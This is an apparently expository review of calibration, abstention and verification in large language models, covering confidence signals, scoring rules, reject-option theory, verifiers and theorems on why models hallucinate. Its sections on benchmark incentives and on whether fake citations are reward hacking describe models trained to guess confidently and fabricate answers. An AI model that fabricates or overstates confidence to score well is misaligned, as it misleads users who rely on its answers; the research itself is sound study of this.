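# Calibration, abstention and verification in large language models: how the signals are trained and whether they guide what the model says

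## The signals and where they enter a system

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Calibration, abstention and verification are the usual remedies. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Abstention means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong, not because the request is harmful. Verification means using a program or a model to judge whether an answer is correct. Each yields a signal about how far to trust an answer. The signal may shape what the model says, or an engineer may attach it to an existing answer. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of system can display "80% confident" below an answer.

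### How a model is built

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the true probabilities, but only for the next token. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) distinguish this next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are right. They report that models that have only been pretrained are somewhat well calibrated in both respects.

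Post-training covers everything after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to learn by predicting text, but on a smaller set of example conversations. If the examples contain stated confidences or admissions of ignorance, the model learns to produce those too. In preference training, people (or a model standing in for them) compare pairs of answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they pick. The judges' preferences about hedging influence the model at this stage, whether or not anyone intended it.

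Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judges with a checker. The checker compares the model's final answer with a known solution, and a correct answer earns a reward. The basic reward does not depend on the model's confidence, although designers can add a term that does. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, notes that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning. Mattei and Loureiro say the same and extend the point to chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

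The model's weights are fixed when it answers, but an engineer can still prompt it for a numerical confidence estimate, sample several answers, read its internal activations, set a threshold or call a verifier.

### Five sources of confidence

Token-probability confidence takes the least computation to obtain. It is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own answer, so it reflects the wording as well as the model's belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, a model may give each phrasing a low probability even if it is sure of the claim. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest models were well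 calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options, but calibration got markedly worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above".

Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100. This method works with any system that outputs text, including commercial ones that hide their probabilities. But the model generates the score as it does any other text, and only training ties it to the chance that the answer is right. Lin and colleagues trained this connection by fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on answers to arithmetic questions, each labelled with the model's own success rate on that type of question.

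P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability of "(A)". Because the model judges one fixed answer, the score doesn't depend on how probability is divided among paraphrases. They found the task harder when the model had written the proposed answer than when a human had, and without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50%. It improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question, at least for short answers. The probability of each label can also be split across spellings, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) pools several versions of "True" and "False", with and without capitals or a leading space.

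Another approach, self-consistency, samples several answers to the same question and uses the share that agree as the confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it requires generating several full answers for each question. It also measures only how stable the answers are. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception in all ten answers.

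A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, to predict whether the model's answer will be right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations across layers at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and fitted a linear probe to them. Running such a probe takes less computation than generating one token, but fitting it requires labelled questions and access to the model's internals.

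| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | The probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
| Verbal confidence | Text output only | A few tokens, or a stretch of reasoning |
| P(True) | The probability of one token | One token, more if the model reasons first |
| Self-consistency | Text output only | Several full answers |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled training questions | Less than one token |

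These numbers may not measure the same thing. Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in a response from confidence about a question. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 of 100 samples. The ideal confidence about the question is 0.6, but the ideal confidence in any one answer is 1 or 0, because that answer is either right or wrong. Self-consistency and probes given only the question are closer to measuring confidence about the question, while P(True) in its original form measures confidence in the answer. Comparisons between methods can mislead if they ignore this difference.

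### Calibration and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the standard measurement. Sort the answers into groups (bins) by confidence. In each group, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (size of group ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

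For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the answers in the first bin are right, its accuracy is 75% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If 22 in the second bin are right, its accuracy is 55% and the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

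If the model gave each of those 100 answers a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be zero, because 67 of them are right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help identify the 33 wrong answers.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always says 67% scores 0.5, and the original model, with its ECE of 0.11, scores about 0.61. A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is about 0.32.

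Kadavath and colleagues trained a version of their model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, the predictor was already very good at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly (AUROC 0.928), but its probabilities were far off. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987, but reduced the squared error of the probabilities from 0.194 to 0.042.

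Temperature scaling is a simple fix for a model whose confidence scores rank its answers well but are too high or too low. It divides the model's raw scores, called logits, by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Developers fit T on labelled examples held out from training. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of an image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a preference-trained model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting T to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't fix.

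Temperature scaling never changes which option gets the highest probability on a given question, so it doesn't affect accuracy. The common claim that it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence holds for two-option judgements such as true or false, but not always when there are more options. Suppose one question has two options at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has four at 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. The second question has the higher top confidence, but at a temperature of 2 the top values become about 0.55 and 0.43, so the first now ranks higher. Although rescaling can change the ranking in this way, it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

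Fitting the temperature on a small, easy calibration set can make overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on that set, the best-fitting temperature goes to zero, which means total certainty.

### Why the Brier score pays for honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, averaged over answers. Lower is better. Let p be the true chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The expected loss is

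L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

For a reported confidence q and a true probability p, the expected Brier loss L(q) has derivative 2(q − p). This is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at q = p, and both overstating and understating confidence increase it. This property makes the Brier score attractive as a training reward. The loss can also be written as L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where the first term is the loss from misreporting and the second is uncertainty that no report can remove.

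Squaring the difference matters because a model trained on the plain absolute difference would learn to overstate its certainty. The expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q, so the best report would be 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

The 100 answers show how the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The original model, which gives confidences of 90% and 60%, scores 0.226. The model that gives 67% every time scores slightly better, at 0.221, although it separates nothing. Correcting the original model's confidences to 75% and 55% lowers its score to about 0.212, the best of the three. A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is weak at calibration or at separating right answers from wrong ones.

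Yang and colleagues scored several signals against the share of 100 sampled responses that were correct. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, verbal confidence from the open model Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 that random numbers would have scored. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.189 with the same method. The two scores fell to 0.027 and 0.022 after the team applied isotonic regression, which maps stated confidence to corrected confidence using a fitted curve that never decreases. But a constant low number already scores well on questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. The drop therefore shows that the stated confidence was far too high, but not that the model could pick out the few questions it would get right.

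### From a number to a decision to abstain

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. Neither coverage nor accuracy on the answered questions means much without the other. If the model above declines the 40 questions to which it gave 60% confidence, coverage is 60% and accuracy on answered questions rises from 67% to 75%. Declining 40 questions at random would, on average, leave accuracy at 67%.

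Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, test whether abstention is targeted or indiscriminate by letting the model abstain and then requiring its best guess. They can then count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. In the worked example, abstention catches 18 of the 33 errors (55%) and keeps 45 of the 67 right answers (67%). The check is useful because a model can abstain on nearly every question. When Zong and colleagues simply told Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions.

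The classic rule for when a model should decline to answer comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which was written for pattern-recognition systems. As restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the rule is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and c for an abstention. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer when p is above 1 − c. This cut-off is the confidence threshold, t. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where t is 0.8 and the exact probability is irrelevant because the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

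The same reasoning applies to other payoffs. Zong and colleagues announced scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. They do not claim that a language model does this calculation, and experiments are needed to test whether models behave as if they did.

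Overconfidence leads to wrong decisions when the threshold lies between the model's true accuracy and its stated confidence. The model in the example is right on 75% of the questions it marks "90%", so it should answer them when t is 0.7 and decline them when t is 0.8, but it answers them in both cases. Franc and colleagues consider two other goals, the highest coverage at a fixed error rate and the lowest error rate at a fixed coverage, and prove that the best policy for each is again a threshold on expected risk. For these goals, a score that ranks the questions correctly is enough if the cut-off can be set from labelled data. A model that must apply a threshold stated in a prompt has no such data, so its confidence has to match its true accuracy.

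### Verifiers

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct. Exact checkers are ordinary programs that compare a number with a reference solution, run code against tests or check a formal proof. Persuasive wording is unlikely to change their verdict, but they detect only the errors they test for, so code can pass every test and still contain a bug. Many also need a reference solution, which exists for training problems but seldom for a user's question.

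An outcome verifier is a model that reads a question and a complete solution and gives a probability that the final answer is right. Its training labels are easy to collect because they only require knowing which final answers were correct. But since these labels ignore the reasoning, the verifier may learn to approve correct answers reached through bad reasoning. Step-by-step verifiers score each step, so they can locate an error, but they need labels for every step. Other verifiers write a critique before giving a verdict. P(True) is the special case in which a model verifies itself. Calibration and AUROC apply to any verifier that outputs a probability.

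*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a verifier that writes critiques. One model, the prover, defends an answer with three to five checkable sub-claims. Another, the verifier, attacks the weakest sub-claim and then accepts, rejects or challenges again. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system did this for 77% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy on those questions was 84.2%, about 30 percentage points higher than on the rest. A stricter pairing of two GPT-5.4 models reached 97.6% accuracy but covered only 43% of the questions. A verifier still gives verdicts when the questions are too hard for it to judge, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, the answers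 that weaker pairings accepted were no more accurate than the ones they rejected, and sometimes less accurate.

A system can use a verifier during training or when the model answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier's verdict is the reward, so it changes the model's weights and therefore affects every later answer. At answering time, the weights stay fixed, and the system can only use the verdict to select an answer, block it or send it back to the model for revision.

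### Four questions to put to any signal

Zong and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychology of memory between monitoring, which is assessing what one knows, and control, which is using that assessment to guide behaviour. We can split this distinction further into four questions.

1. Does the model hold the signal? Probes, P(True) and repeated sampling all bear on this. A probe can deceive, because it may have learned which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about their own predictor and compared two models of similar ability. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that at least part of the signal was about the model itself.

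2. Does the model report it accurately? *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points to earlier findings that internal activations can carry signals of truthfulness which the text does not express. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) puts figures on such a gap: small instruction-trained models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

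3. Does the model act on it? A model can state 30% confidence and then give the answer anyway, in the same assured tone as always. A signal that changes what the model says, or whether it answers, is a coordinated signal. A check that runs outside the model's own answering process, such as resampling, an external threshold or a separate verifier, is an add-on. Add-ons can make a system safer to use without altering anything the model does.

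4. Was it trained together with the answer? A temperature fitted to a finished model was not, and neither was a probe. Such a signal can go stale, because further training changes the answers and nobody has refitted the number that describes them. If the reward covers both the answer and the stated confidence, the two develop together, though that alone does not guarantee that one guides the other. The deliberation of Sedoc and colleagues gets a plain no here, as both of its models are frozen and the verifier had no part in teaching the prover to answer.

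## What theory predicts about guessing and admitting ignorance

A model may answer wrongly because it cannot detect that it lacks the answer, or because it can detect this but training did not reward admitting it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of both failures. *Nature* published it online in April 2026 (DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w), seven months after the preprint. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, and one of the paper's main examples uses OpenAI's models.

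They claim that next-word training produces hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) even when the training text contains no errors. They also claim that later training could remove hallucinations, but that most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Theorems support the claim about next-word training. The claim about tests rests on a very short proof and an argument about how developers respond to scores.

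### Why next-word training tends towards calibration

The theorems require only a weak form of calibration, measured over whole texts. For the set of texts to which a model gives a probability above some cut-off, m is the total probability the model gives them, and d is their share of the text it is learning to imitate. The miscalibration is δ = |m − d|.

Now multiply the model's probability for each of those texts by a number s, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. The expected training loss becomes

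constant + log(1 − m + s·m) − d·log s

and its slope at s = 1 is m − d. If m is 0.5 and d is 0.4, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 would lower the loss. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss, and is flexible enough to make this adjustment, must therefore have δ close to zero. That is not much of an achievement. A model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible text also has a δ of zero, and it has learned nothing.

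Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning from texts to the meanings of answers. A model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by moving probability away from its most probable answers. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvement remains. They do not prove that real training finds every easy improvement, though they offer weaker results in support. The improvement is also easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore expect calibration in base models (models with pretraining only) that answer briefly, but not necessarily in models that reason at length first.

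The link also weakens in long texts. During training, a model predicts each token after real text, but in use it continues its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors build up as a result, and how the model's uncertainty per token rises above its training loss as the text gets longer.

### From writing valid statements to recognising them

Kalai and colleagues connect writing to a simpler task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label a given statement as valid or as an error. Half the statements in the task come from the training distribution, which they assume is free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. With |V| as the number of valid statements, the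 theorem is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on Is-It-Valid − |V|/|E| − δ

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the task. Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the task. If δ is small, the model must still put about 30% of its probability on statements below the cut-off. Hardly any of that can go to valid statements, because each gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

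The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong replies than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so in the version of the theorem that includes questions, the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. On true-or-false questions the correction is large enough to make the bound useless, so the paper gives a separate result for multiple choice.

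The other correction, δ, keeps the bound correct for models that avoid errors by abstaining. Suppose 90% of the training examples give an answer and 10% abstain, and a model always replies "I don't know". On Is-It-Valid it rejects every correct answer, so its error rate there is 45%, which the bound doubles to 90%. But δ is also 90%, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that makes up a tenth of the data. Subtracting δ brings the bound to zero, which is correct because the model never writes an error.

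The theorem is useful because the causes of misclassification are well understood. One is that the model represents the problem badly. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, gets the same input, "out of", at the end of both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. A better model avoids errors like these. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled the word out and found one.

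### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

Reasoning doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, because there is no pattern to find. The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. Call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and let the singleton rate be the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 99%,

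hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated base model should hallucinate on roughly 20% of birthday questions or more.

The bound would hold even if a model memorised every singleton, meaning every fact it saw only once. Singletons matter because their share of the sample indicates how much the model has never seen. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if a fifth of a sample consists of facts that turned up once, about a fifth of future draws will be new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the rest of the proof. Since the data carry no information about unseen answers, we can imagine drawing those answers after training has ended. The model's expected error rate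 on them is then one half, whatever it accepts or rejects, and doubling that gives the whole unseen share.

The term containing N is about 0.90 with 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless at any realistic singleton rate. With 100 million examples it is about 0.015, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 18% when δ is zero. For large datasets, the bound is close to the best possible. The supplement describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it sees, guesses at random on the rest and abstains at the same rate as in the data. Its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate plus a small error term.

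This fits the fact that models seldom get capital cities wrong, since capitals appear often in training text. Invented references fit less well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that books and papers usually appear several times, so few should be singletons, yet models are known for inventing references. They suggest that neural networks are worse than a database at storing titles. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate alone does not predict which facts a model will invent.

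### Where the bounds stop applying

The preprint argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of the preprint's four authors, describes the work as entirely theoretical and says that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

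The paper also says that a model with good post-training should be poorly calibrated as measured by δ, which compares how often a model writes certain texts with how common they are in its training distribution. Such a model can still express well-calibrated confidence. For example, a model might decline to name a stranger's birthday and say that any guess would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the training text usually gives a date, δ is large even though the stated confidence is exactly right.

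Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid hallucinating, without abstaining, by giving up calibration in the δ sense. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts, and define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. They prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data alone does not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

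The result depends on strong assumptions. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. A real model can work out a sum it has never seen, so it has better grounds for some new statements than for others. The theorems describe the case in which a model has no basis for favoring one unseen statement over another.

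### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing. It should therefore answer whenever p is above zero, even when p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues call this Observation 1. It also holds for models with search tools, since guessing after a failed search still scores more on average than abstaining.

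This holds however accurate the model's confidence is. Even a model with an exact value for p would use it only to choose between candidate answers, never to decide whether to answer. Training a model purely to do well on such tests would therefore not reward it for connecting its confidence with abstention.

To see how common this grading is, the authors examined ten benchmarks, drawn from two leaderboards that combine existing tests and two influential tests with leaderboards of their own. Nine give no credit for "I don't know":

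- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which score multiple-choice accuracy.
- BIG-Bench Hard, which uses multiple choice or exact matching.
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH, which compare an answer with a reference.
- IFEval, which checks whether a response followed instructions.
- SWE-bench, which runs tests on a software patch.
- Humanity's Last Exam, which scores expert questions as right or wrong.

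The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the authors expect "I don't know" to earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

The count covers leaderboards chosen for their influence, as they stood in June 2025, so it is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that does include tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but a model could score perfectly on that measure by answering every question wrong with a stated confidence of 0%.

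### What a penalty changes

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when p(1 + L) > L, so the confidence threshold is

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of two thirds.) A test can set the same threshold t without negative scores by awarding t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. This is Chow's 1970 rule with the penalties written differently, and exams with negative marking have long used it.

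Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that each question should state how errors and abstentions will be scored, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and cautious models will do better on some tests and bold ones on others. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when unsure if an error loses nine points. To do this well, it must be able to compare its chance of being right with a number given in the question. They call this ability behavioural calibration. They want open rubrics added to the main benchmarks because they expect developers to give a separate hallucination test less weight.

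### Rescoring two OpenAI models

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the penalty matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two small reasoning models on these questions. GPT-5-mini, which the post calls gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The table applies different penalties to those figures.

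| Penalty per error (L) | Threshold (t) | GPT-5-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −212 | −651 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 or more, both models do worse than one that never answers, which would score 0, because even GPT-5-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. Neither model was told about a penalty, so these scores do not show how well either would respond to a stated one.

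Figures in the *Nature* article suggest that GPT-5-mini achieved its lower error rate by abstaining on questions it was less likely to get right, rather than indiscriminately. In a new run under ordinary conditions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Answering nearly everything raised its share of right answers by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of those it gave under ordinary conditions.

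Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, which was lower than GPT-5-mini's accuracy. In the ordinary run, GPT-5-mini had the lower accuracy, 16.0% compared with 20.6%, because it withheld answers, some of which were correct. The article makes a similar case with a check that compares two sampled answers. This check lowers accuracy under ordinary grading but raises scores when the rubric is open.

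### Are incentives the main cause?

Observation 1 describes the best strategy for getting a high score on a test. It explains why released models hallucinate only if developers choose data, methods and models by those scores. The paper states that they do, which is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how strongly this affects any model's behaviour. GPT-5-mini suggests that the effect is limited, because OpenAI released it when nearly all the leading benchmarks rewarded guessing, even though it abstained on half of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy than its predecessor.

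Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of ability and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 requests for citations, some about well-known works, some about real but obscure ones, and some with no correct citation. A model that merely lacks knowledge should behave much the same on the obscure and the impossible requests, because it can't produce a real citation for either. A model that training has rewarded for citations that look convincing should behave differently on the two.

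Across twelve versions of open-weight models, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. However, the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, and the post-trained models might simply have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

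A different explanation is that models distinguish poorly between their right and wrong answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in earlier work on factual questions, it lost about 28% of them. The loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

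The exact losses depend on the simulated distribution of confidence, but the objection holds more generally. A new scoring rule can lead developers to accept more abstention in exchange for fewer errors, but it does not by itself make a model better at identifying its errors. Yona and colleagues add that companies are often unwilling to give up so many right answers, so a commercial reason to guess could remain after any reform of the leaderboards. Yona and colleagues would rather have models give doubtful answers with an honest hedge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme, which sorts responses into right, wrong and abstain, is deliberately simple and leaves out hedging.

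They also admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that obeys every threshold in a test must choose its own in ordinary use. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. In their examples, a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. The user may not mention the stakes or the reason for asking.

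## Calibration measured before and after post-training

Theory gives a reason to expect base models to be well calibrated when they answer briefly, but that reason no longer applies once post-training begins. Kadavath and colleagues tested one model at successive stages and found that adjusting a single temperature largely corrected the preference-trained model's poor calibration. This suggests that the training had sharpened the model's probabilities without scrambling their order. The poor calibration had not surprised them, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Similarly, in an earlier test for gender bias, a preference-trained model scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

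OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) included calibration plots for a commercial model from before and after post-training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) cites it among the works that observed overconfidence in neural networks, and suggests that the reward models used in preference training are one cause. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) treated it as established that preference training harms calibration. They found that the size of the harm varied too much for a single temperature to correct, so they trained a predictor to set one for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

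Changing the temperature doesn't fix overconfident wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models were still more likely to use confident phrases than hedges at the highest temperature, and a reward model gave hedged wording the lowest score.

### Preference training makes probabilities more extreme

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) repeated the temperature test on four newer models with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon gave them 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence rose in all four models, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, the calibration error of the two stages differed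 by at most 0.015 and their AUROC by at most 0.016. So preference training made these models' probabilities more extreme but left the ranking of answers by confidence almost unchanged, as the earlier experiment had suggested.

Multiple choice is the easy case for token probabilities. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and called an answer high-confidence if this mean was at least 0.95. They followed Tulu 3, an open recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR. DPO trains directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The table's last column is calculated from their figures.

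| Tulu 3 stage | High-confidence and right (% of all questions) | High-confidence and wrong (% of all questions) | Share of high-confidence answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 0.3 | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3 | 1.2 | 92% |
| DPO | 21.3 | 2.8 | 88% |
| RLVR | 24.6 | 3.8 | 87% |

Huang and colleagues stress that high-confidence errors rose from 63 to 852, but high-confidence right answers also rose, by about five for every extra error. The last column is better evidence of miscalibration, because answers with a confidence of 95% or more should be right at least 95% of the time, and only the base model's are. These figures cover only the top of the confidence range, so they don't give an ECE or AUROC for any stage.

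Answer length can distort this measure, but it hardly changed between the Tulu 3 stages. In another recipe, Zephyr, high-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then jumped to 655 after DPO. The fall was an artefact of longer answers. The fine-tuned model used sentences of about ten tokens where the base model had used three tokens, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" pulled the average confidence below the 0.95 cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.80, high-confidence errors rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, from 1,341 to 1,473.

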